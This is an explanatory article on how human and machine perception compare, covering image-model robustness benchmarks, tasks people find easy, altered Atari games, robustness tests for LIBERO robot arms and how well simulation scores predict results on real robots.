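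Researchers can make a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. This failure may be less damning than it seems, because people's eyes may not pick up the changes, and some are too small for a screen to display. One group looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. To make the networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add features that looked doglike to people as well, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

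Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. If a difference remains, it is more likely to be a real difference in ability. In one of his examples, nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned to tell whether two objects were touching. Neither poor human eyesight nor different answer options can explain this difference, because people do better at the task and both sides chose between the same two answers.

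### How long people look

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested image models and more than 500 people on the three-dimensional shape of objects. In a typical trial, two pictures showed one object from different angles, a third showed a different object, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people averaged 78 and the best model, a version of DINOv2, scored 44.

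Earlier experiments had found rough parity between people and models when people saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People did better than models only when they had longer, partly because they could then move their eyes from one relevant feature to the next. A researcher could therefore correctly report either parity, if people get a single glance, or a large human lead, if they have time to look properly.

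At least one newer model has closed the gap. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, which was trained on sets of pictures taken at different places in the same scene to work out where each camera had been and how far away everything was. VGGT was not trained on the odd-one-out task, so the researchers used the confidence values it attaches to its distance estimates. If two pictures show the same object, many points in one correspond to points in the other, and confidence should be high. The researchers counted the picture whose pairings had the lowest confidence as VGGT's choice.

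VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The result supports a claim of human-level accuracy on the task, but not superhuman accuracy.

The same experiment shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how researchers obtain its answer. DINOv2-Large scored only 28.5 when the researchers directly compared its descriptions of the three pictures. Those descriptions must have contained much of the necessary information, because VGGT uses DINOv2-Large unchanged as its first stage and its later stages work from them. In the 2024 study, too, a small classifier trained on similar trials got better results from the models than direct comparison did. A low score may therefore mean that a model's description of a picture lacks the answer, or only that the researchers' method didn't extract it.

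Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how hard pictures were by the shortest exposure people needed to recognise the object, and found that benchmarks lean towards easy pictures. A model's average score on such a benchmark mostly reflects its performance on pictures that people can recognise at a glance. The average could hide a weakness on pictures that take people longer, like the weakness in snow in the road-sign example.

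### Distorted images

For years, people were far better than networks at recognising objects in noisy or blurred pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best models had largely caught up in accuracy. But the distortions, like ObjectNet's unusual positions, may simply have become familiar to the models, because many pictures on the web are blurred, grainy or badly compressed.

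Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *LAION-C* by using six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small pictures that match its colours. Three others redraw it in short vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways as if the file were damaged, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The last two cover it with geometric shapes or patches from other photographs. Each distortion has five strengths, and each picture shows one of 16 kinds of object, such as a boat or a snake.

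The researchers tested 58 models and 19 students on the pictures, with the students working in a darkened laboratory. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They completed 11,400 trials in total and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. They practised on different distortions, so the ones in the test were new to them too.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score |
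|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Shifted strips | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Patches | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

This is strong evidence against the blanket claim that image models are fragile. Li and colleagues tried many distortions and deliberately kept some that were difficult for models. Each student saw 300 pictures per distortion, so the margin of error on an individual score is less than 6 points. EVA-G beat the best person by 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions. Even GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, averaged 54.1%, well above the average person.

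EVA-G's overall lead depends on the choice of distortions. On mosaics, lines and shifted strips, the best people average 64.0% and EVA-G 57.7%, so a benchmark with only those three would have shown people ahead. On the other three, the best people average 46.5% and EVA-G 77.2%. The "best person" score of 55.2% over the whole test combines results from different students, because each student saw only two of the six distortions.

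The models may also have used cues other than the object. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models probably recognise the remaining background. Background cues help only when objects appear in their usual surroundings.

Li and colleagues trained one model on more than 336,000 pictures with these distortions, which raised its average accuracy on the test from 57% to 88%. People, and models without this training, therefore miss much of the usable information in the pictures.

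### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide. Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, and the measure compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

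Suppose a person and a model each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 pictures and both to be wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82. If they actually agree on 86, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. In that case they both fail on the same three pictures, and each fails on seven that the other gets right. κ would be 1 if they failed on the same ten pictures, and −0.11 if they had no mistakes in common.

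In *LAION-C*, κ between models and people reached at most about 0.45, which is roughly the same range as for older models on older distortions. Accuracy had risen greatly, but the models' mistakes had not become noticeably more like people's. *LAION-C* can't show whether 0.45 is low, because that would also require κ for pairs of people, and only one person saw each picture.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used older data in which four people had seen each type and strength of distortion. They also dealt with a second problem, which is that the strengths of different distortions aren't comparable. Nobody can say from the settings alone how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. Xu and colleagues therefore put every condition on one scale, according to how much it lowers human accuracy:

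Δ = (L_distorted − L_clear) / s_clear

Here L is people's average accuracy after a logit transformation, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The divisor, s_clear, is the standard deviation of the transformed scores on clear pictures. For example, if people get 95% of clear pictures right and 80% of blurred ones, L falls from 2.94 to 1.39. If s_clear is 0.5, Δ is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. A loss of contrast that also gives −3.1 is equally hard for people, so the two conditions can be compared directly.

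The conditions fell into four groups. In the hardest, people did no better than guessing, so their mistakes reveal little about how they see. In the easiest, models were usually more accurate than people, though people often did better on heavily blurred pictures. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to matching people's mistakes as well as other people do. Moderately hard pictures were a partial exception. When a model and a person both got one of these wrong, several models gave the person's wrong answer nearly as often as a second person would.

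Whether different mistakes are a drawback depends on how someone uses the model. In the example with 100 pictures, at least one of the person and the model is right on 97, so the model could be a valuable second reader. But a supervisor who checks only the pictures that look difficult would miss many of the model's errors.

The same kinds of trials can be hard for people and models. People were right 63.0% of the time on the trials where VGGT's confidence was lowest, compared with 92.5% where it was highest. This suggests that similar trials are hard for people and VGGT, although it is a looser test than error consistency because it compares averages over groups of trials.

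### Tasks that people find easy

The task in *LAION-C* was to name the main object in each image. People have outperformed models by much wider margins on tasks such as following a line, counting shapes or comparing two outlines.

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models they tested, got about half of them right, while adults got 94.1%. The difference was especially large on a task that involves following lines through crossings, where people scored 89.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2%. GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on this task, though it did much worse overall.

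In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with three children aged six or seven on ten tasks, including reading clocks and assembling jigsaws. GPT-5 scored highest on visual memory tasks (82) and lowest on visual tracking tasks (48). Some mistakes seem to have come from relying on prior knowledge instead of the picture. For example, when shown a cat with five legs and asked how many it had, models often answered four.

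*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark designed around tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. For example, a program draws a tangle of loops, so that the correct answer is known exactly, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph of ropes on driftwood. The benchmark has 17 kinds of task, with five pictures of each. Three people each scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, and they needed 34 seconds per picture on average. GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 10.6% of the pictures, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

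The scoring is strict, so someone who counts 12 regions when there are 10 gets no credit. But near misses don't account for most of the models' mistakes. When asked to follow a path and list what it passed, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps. When asked to find differences between two panels, some answered "none" almost every time. Giving GPT-5.5 much more computation for reasoning raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

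*Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests the ability to infer what a scene implies, such as why somebody has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered its questions in their own words, as the models did. The people's answers were 93.1% correct overall and 85.7% correct on the 63 questions where they felt unsure. The researchers attribute 53% of the models' failures to misreading something visible and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts.

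| Test | People | Their score | Best model tested | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Adults | 94.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 |
| KidVis | Three children | 95.3 | GPT-5 | 67.3 |
| ActiveVision | Three people | 96.1 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6 |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Twenty people | 93.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 |

Three people would be far too few if the scores were close, but the gaps here are all large. People led GPT-5.5 by more than 85 points, while the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality for its score on 85 pictures is about 15 points.

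Firestone's distinction applies here because the models in the main ActiveVision test had no tools. When Zhang and colleagues let three of them write and run image-processing code, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, and GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%. So a good part of the deficit came from the test conditions. But with code, Claude Fable 5 took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63 per picture, and none of the three models solved any of the tangles of loops. They also accepted results that were visibly wrong in their own intermediate pictures, such as a maze route that went through a hedge.

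Having to answer in words may also handicap models. People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture, so Chen and colleagues let image generators mark their answers on it. Performance improved promisingly on some tasks, including following lines, but the results were still unreliable.

### What newer models can do

Such scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 30.0% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, far below GPT-6 Astra. None of the four papers tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their results can't establish whether those models still score below people on every test, or by how much.

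The broadest recent comparison is by Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, who ran six general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks and grouped the results into 34 abilities. They give a human score for 16 of these. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat it on five and fell short on eleven. A selection shows how widely the results vary:

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
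| Mathematical questions about pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Two-dimensional spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reasoning about 3D scenes and multiple views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

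The model is clearly ahead of people at mathematics problems based on pictures, and about level with them at reading text. The fifth ability on which it leads is understanding medical images, where it scores 86.0 and people score 45.5. The human scores come from the individual benchmarks, and the significance of that lead depends on whether the people tested were radiologists.

Marr's definition of vision included finding where things are, and general-purpose models are weaker at this when they have to give a measurement. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's depth maps captured the broad layout of a scene but smoothed over fine surfaces and edges. When the models reconstructed a scene from several views, the best result had about 2.3 times the error of a specialised model.

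Tests from November 2026 include versions of Gemini 4, but their reported results compare models only with each other. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three attempts, two more than GPT-6 Astra. In *MarrBench* (2026), which covers classic vision tasks, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.2 points against 60.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the margins of error overlap widely. In a picture of a circuit board, Gemini 4 Argon found both defects, while the other two models missed a thin trace.

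Counting still seems especially hard for models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 2,876 questions. All eight failed all three attempts on 16% of the questions overall, but on 61.8% of the counting questions. These figures don't include GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and ranked first alone in 11 of the benchmark's 21 abilities.

### Tests chosen because models fail them

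Researchers who want a difficult benchmark look for tasks at which models fail, so the resulting gaps between models and people may be weak evidence about vision in general. Suppose there are 1,000 everyday visual tasks and a model beats people at 900 of them. A benchmark made from the other 100 would show people far ahead. Rasheed and colleagues say they prioritized benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so their count of five abilities out of sixteen is a poor estimate of how much of human vision GPT-6 Astra can match. This preference probably also explains GPT-6 Astra's low score for visual recognition, since models passed the human baseline on ImageNet, a recognition benchmark, years ago.

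Selection can also produce a gap by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question in a large pool right. If the designers keep only the questions it got wrong, it scores zero on them, but it would get about half right on a second attempt. This is unlikely to explain the ActiveVision results, because a program generated the pictures for each kind of task, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step in which they discarded pictures that models had solved.

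*Humanity's Sixth Sense* kept only about 15% of its original questions, and it required reviewers to agree unanimously on the answer to each. This requirement makes a high human score much more likely, so the human score of 93.1% should not be treated as people's accuracy on questions about scenes in general. But it doesn't explain why the best model failed on nearly half of the questions, even though they had clear answers.

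The choice of tasks is harder to defend than the choice of questions. *BabyVision* and *KidVis* draw on research into children's vision, so their categories are partly independent of what models find hard. Zhang and colleagues also drew on psychology, but they designed tasks that a model couldn't solve from a single description of the picture. *LAION-C* also looked for pictures that would be hard for models, but the best models still outscored people.

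The claim that a model has superhuman perception in general covers all of the main visual abilities, so one ordinary ability at which people are far better is enough to refute it, no matter how researchers found that ability. Likewise, *LAION-C* refutes the claim that models always do worse than people on unfamiliar pictures. But to say how often a model would fail in everyday use, researchers would need a sample of tasks that reflects that use.

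Some operations in ActiveVision also occur in skilled work. Radiologists have to search a whole image, and engineers trace wires. People are not always good at this either. Zhang and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which readers had never looked directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed. A model might well do better against people on a test made from those X-rays than on a photograph of tangled ropes.

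## Simulated robots and games with small changes

When a model fails on an unfamiliar task, the cause is often hard to identify because the task differs from the model's training in many ways. Games and simulated robots allow a more controlled test, in which researchers keep the task but change one thing, such as an object's colour or the camera's position, and measure the change in success rate. If people find the changed version no harder, a large drop suggests that the model relied on something the task doesn't require.

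A simulator also makes very large tests possible. One study described below ran 881,500 attempts. At one minute each, they would take a physical robot about 20 months of nonstop operation.

### Scores in Atari games

The best-known test for game-playing agents is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The games count points on very different scales, so researchers convert the results into a human-normalised score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used in 2015:

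score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The three quantities are the points earned by the agent, by random play and by a professional games tester. Random play therefore scores 0% and the tester 100%.

An agent can average far above the human score of 100% and still play many of the games badly. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier agent, MuZero, scored 27,469% on Beam Rider. An agent with that score and 0% on the other 56 games would average 27,469 / 57, or 482%. MuZero's actual average was 5,662%, but it beat the human score on only 51 games and did no better than random play on Venture. Badia and colleagues therefore also cap each game's score at 100% before averaging. This gives MuZero 89.9% and their own agent, Agent57, 100%, because Agent57 beat the human score on all 57 games. Without the cap, Agent57's average was lower than MuZero's.

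The percentages also depend on how close the tester came to perfect play. On Skiing, random play earns −17,098 points, the tester earned −4,337 and the best possible result is −3,272, so a perfect player would score only 108%. Scores of thousands of percent are possible only in games where the tester was very far from the maximum.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of Skiing, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second, to beat the human tester's score. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that beat the human scores on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

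### Easier versions of the same games

These agents play the same games in testing as in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of the games, most of which they designed to be easier. The games' source code isn't public, so they overwrote values in the console's memory during play.

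In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's position without looking at the ball. To test for this shortcut, the researchers made the opponent stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. The table shows the points that three standard kinds of agent earned before and after this change and five others.

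| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars parked | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

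In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN could no longer do this once the traffic had stopped. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents put fighting before the rescue, which would explain why they earned almost nothing once the monkeys were gone.

The researchers also tested people online, using one changed version of each of 15 games. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. People's average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half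 its score in 10 of the 15 games.

This comparison favours people in two ways. They always played the changed version last, so practice alone may have raised their scores. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not. But the agents had already trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, so a little more practice on the original game would hardly have helped DQN cross a road full of parked cars.

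IMPALA's average over all the changes still stayed above the level of expert players. This average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a single enormous score affects it less than it affects the averages above. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that first pick out the objects on the screen and then decide what to do. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to how the games worked still affected them. The study didn't include Agent57 or its faster successor, so it doesn't show whether the agents that beat the human score on every game are equally fragile.

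### A robot test that repeats its training scenes

For robot arms, the most widely used test of this kind starts from LIBERO, a set of household tasks for a simulated arm. Its four suites focus on spatial relations, objects, goals and longer tasks. Each suite has ten tasks, and a model attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts. Most of the systems tested are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They learn from 50 demonstrations of each task, which people recorded by steering the arm remotely.

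Leading models succeed in well over 90% of attempts, and with 2,000 attempts the margin of error is only about 1 point. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A model could therefore score close to 100% by reaching for the place where the salad dressing always stands, without looking for it.

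Zhou and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities by changing the scene. When they removed the salad dressing, the model still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a tin of soup there, it picked up the soup. It moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd". Two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. A newer model, π0.5, tolerated about twice that distance.

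In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. It had apparently learned the two sequences of movements but not how to join them.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models while changing the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the amount of image noise. Some models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary attempts, but in only 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint and 6.6% with a different starting pose. Changes to the lighting and background generally lowered success rates less.

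A second camera on the robot's wrist explains part of this pattern. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Changes in lighting mostly affect the main camera's view, so they reduce success less for a model that relies on its wrist camera.

Rewording the instructions reduced performance surprisingly little. To find out why, the researchers gave the model OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its performance on the object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. If a scene appears with only one task in training, a model can identify the task from the picture and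 do well without learning to use the instruction. Similarly, medical models can answer without using the X-ray when the question makes the answer predictable.

OpenVLA-OFT's success fell by 15.6 points when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. The words must have had some effect, so these figures don't quite support their conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing content to the instructions in *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT failed almost every time. So unfamiliar words can disrupt this model's behaviour, even though it doesn't reliably use familiar ones to choose the right object.

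### Changes to the robot itself

A robot's hardware changes over time. Someone bumps a camera, the gripper pads wear down, or the arm starts to move slightly too far on each command. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes eleven hardware conditions like these, each at five levels of severity. From the mildest level to the most severe, the main camera's turn grows from 2 to 25 degrees, and commands go from 5% to 50% too strong or too weak.

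The eight models that attempted all four suites had a pooled success rate of 93.2% with unchanged hardware. It fell to 91.4% at the mildest level of change, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Cui and colleagues confirmed that every condition was solvable, either by a model or by a control program that knew about the fault. Impossible conditions therefore can't explain the drop, though some individual attempts may still have been impossible.

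The models differed in which faults they could tolerate. X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of attempts when the researchers rotated the direction of every movement, but in only 29.5% when they moved the main camera. π0.5 scored about 75% in both cases. X-VLA's commands specify where the hand should end up, so each new command can correct whatever error remains. Many other models' commands specify a movement from the current position, so errors can accumulate, a problem described in the theory of imitation learning.

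When the researchers gave the models a noisy report of the hand's position, success stayed at 93.1%, presumably because the models could see the hand. OpenVLA-OFT's success on one suite fell from 96% to 47% when they put the same noise into the controller that moves the arm.

An altered test can also distinguish between models that the ordinary test can't tell apart. Chen and colleagues tested seven models for *LIBERO-MOR*. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of ordinary attempts, and in 40% to 63% on average over 22 kinds of change. AVA-VLA and CogACT scored 95% and 94% on the ordinary tasks, a difference well within the margin of error for 200 attempts each. Under the changes, they scored 49.7% and 58.3%.

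### Recovering from a failure

The tests described so far change the conditions before the robot starts. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from situations in which a robot's own actions have gone wrong. The researchers collected 2,178 such situations by running six models on 130 simulated tasks, and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the robot only has to try again. At the second, it has to adjust its movement because the object has shifted a little. At the third, it must first put the object right, for example by returning a displaced bowl to a usable position. At the hardest, it has to clear away something else that now blocks the task.

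OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94% to 98% of ordinary attempts, depending on the suite, but in only 16% to 33% of attempts that began after a failure. It recovered in 39% to 57% of cases at the easiest level and in 0% to 9% at the hardest.

An ordinary success rate can easily hide this weakness. If a robot gets into trouble in a share q of its runs and recovers from a share r of those, its overall success rate is

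1 − q(1 − r)

If something goes wrong in 3% of runs, a robot that recovers 20% of the time succeeds in 97.6% of runs, and one that recovers 90% of the time succeeds in 99.7%. In a messier environment where something goes wrong in 40% of runs, the same robots would succeed in 68% and 96%.

The measured recovery rates probably underestimate how often these models recover in general. Liu and colleagues counted a situation as a failure only if carrying on would not have completed the task, so the test excludes slips that a model corrected along the way.

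The models also recovered more often when they planned fewer movements at a time and so looked again sooner. Extra training helped less. Adding human demonstrations of recovery to the training data raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate by 0.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the suite.

### Broader skill or a new target

Scores on the altered tasks have since risen sharply. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 models on LIBERO-Plus. None had trained on its altered scenes, and eleven score above 80%. The paper's own model, also called CogACT2, scores 94.6%. The table compares it with two of the models that Fei and colleagues tested a year earlier.

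| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 91.1% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 93.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 99.6% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 95.9% |
| Layout of the objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 90.2% |

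The best vision-language-action models therefore no longer break down in this simulator when someone moves the camera. It is less clear whether the models have become more adaptable in general or developers have learned to handle these seven changes in particular.

A version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes illustrates the second possibility. Cui and colleagues tested this version on their hardware faults. It scored 5 to 20 points higher than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT on the three main-camera faults, which resemble changes in LIBERO-Plus. On the other eight faults, the two versions scored within 2 points of each other.

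CogACT2 had no such training, but its training data did vary several of the same factors. Besides 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations, it was trained on still photographs into which a program had drawn a robot arm. The program varied the camera's position relative to the robot, the arm's starting pose, the brightness and the image noise. As with web-scale training and ObjectNet, the model had already been trained on these kinds of change in other scenes, so its LIBERO-Plus score is little evidence of how it would handle a kind of change that wasn't in its training data.

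On LIBERO-PRO, CogACT2 scores 98.9% when the instruction is reworded and 87.7% when the objects look different, but 32.7% when the objects are in new places and 33.5% when the task itself changes. These are still the best results among the 12 models compared, and several of the others score below 5% on moved objects. For the eight models with scores on both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, the rank correlation between their LIBERO-Plus results and their LIBERO-PRO results is about 0.45 for moved objects and 0.36 for changed tasks. With so few models, either figure could be due to chance.

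The evidence of transfer to the hardware faults is better. The five models tested on both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG rank in the same order by average on each: π0.5, Cosmos Policy, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and NORA. But some of the changes in the two tests are alike. On the four faults that leave the camera image unchanged, π0.5 still ranks first and NORA last, while Cosmos Policy drops from second to fourth.

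Testing models on changes that were unpublished when they were trained could settle the question. A model with a broad skill should lose about as little on the new changes as on the familiar ones. If developers have only fitted the old test, the advantage should shrink as the changes become less like those in that test. LIBERO-RIG appeared only a month before CogACT2, so running CogACT2 on LIBERO-RIG's invisible faults would be a good start.

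### How much the choice of changes matters

The average score on *LIBERO-MOR* depends on which changes the researchers chose, as with the picture distortions in *LAION-C*. Ten of the 22 changes affect the image and two affect the surroundings, so a model with poor vision will get a low average. When a robot is in use, how often each change occurs matters more. If the camera has moved in 5% of runs and everything is normal in the rest, π0's success rate would be 0.95 × 94.2 + 0.05 × 15.8, or 90.3%. A factory that bolts its camera to the wall might never have this problem, while a household robot that starts each task in a different pose would fail most of the time.

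Of these tests, only the altered Atari games compare people with machines. The results for robot arms therefore show how well a model keeps a skill when conditions change, but not whether it is better or worse than a person. Researchers could measure this by having people steer the simulated arm using the same camera views, with the same faults and time limits. People would surely cope with a new tablecloth, but they might do badly with an arm that moves 25 degrees off course. If they did, a model's failure on that test would be weaker evidence of a difference between models and people.

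Tests in a simulator also cover only what its makers have modelled. Researchers can turn a simulated camera by exactly 2 degrees and change nothing else. When someone knocks a real camera, the focus and lighting may also change, so a policy that copes with each change separately could still fail when they happen together.

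## Whether simulation scores predict success on real robots

A policy that succeeds in every altered scene in LIBERO may still fail on a real kitchen table. How well its score predicts real performance depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world, and researchers can measure that match by running the same policies in both.

### What a simulator leaves out

A physics simulator repeatedly calculates where each object is and which forces act on it. The calculations require numbers that nobody has measured for most household objects, such as how slippery they are and how their weight is distributed. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, which simulates two real robot set-ups. They gave each object a uniform density and took its friction from typical values for its material.

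A small error in a simulator's friction value can change whether a grip holds or slips. Suppose two fingers each squeeze a half-kilogram mug with force F. The mug stays up if 2μF is at least its weight of 4.9 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator uses μ = 0.5, a squeeze of 4.9 newtons is enough. If the real value is 0.4, each finger must squeeze with about 6.1 newtons. A policy that squeezes with 5.5 newtons would then always lift the mug in simulation but drop it whenever a real robot tried.

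Many simulators also leave out latency, the delay between an event and the system's response, and some pause the simulated world while the policy computes its next move. If a real robot's camera and motors together take a tenth of a second and its hand moves at half a metre per second, the hand will be five centimetres from where the image showed it by the time the motors respond. Real cameras produce noise and blur that simulated ones often lack.

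Some things are hard to simulate. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for automatically testing policies on real robot arms, left a cloth task out of its comparison with SIMPLER because the simulator didn't support soft objects. SIMPLER's own tasks mostly involve rigid objects such as cans and drawers, so its results are weak evidence of how well a policy would handle laundry on a real robot.

These simplifications can make a score too high or too low. Training in a simulator rewards any behaviour that works there, including behaviour that relies on the simulator's flaws. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that some navigation policies exploited such flaws. For example, if a simulated robot can slide along a wall that would stop a real one, a policy may learn to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, and its simulated score will be too high. A policy trained on recordings of real robots can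 score too low, because the simulator's images differ from those recordings. One such policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulator's standard robot arm but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts after the researchers recoloured the arm to look like the real one.

### Two measures of agreement

Li and colleagues wanted a simulator to show which of two policies works better on real robots, so that developers could choose between them without running hundreds of real trials. They didn't expect it to reproduce real success rates exactly. They measured the agreement between simulated and real results in two ways.

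One is the Pearson correlation. If policy i has success rate xᵢ on the real robot and yᵢ in the simulator, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

This is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The other is a penalty for wrong rankings, the mean maximum rank violation or MMRV. For each policy, we look for others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in success rate among them, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these numbers over all policies, so lower is better. Here is an invented example with three policies and two simulators:

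| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Policy B | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Policy C | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| MMRV | | 0.033 | 0.20 |

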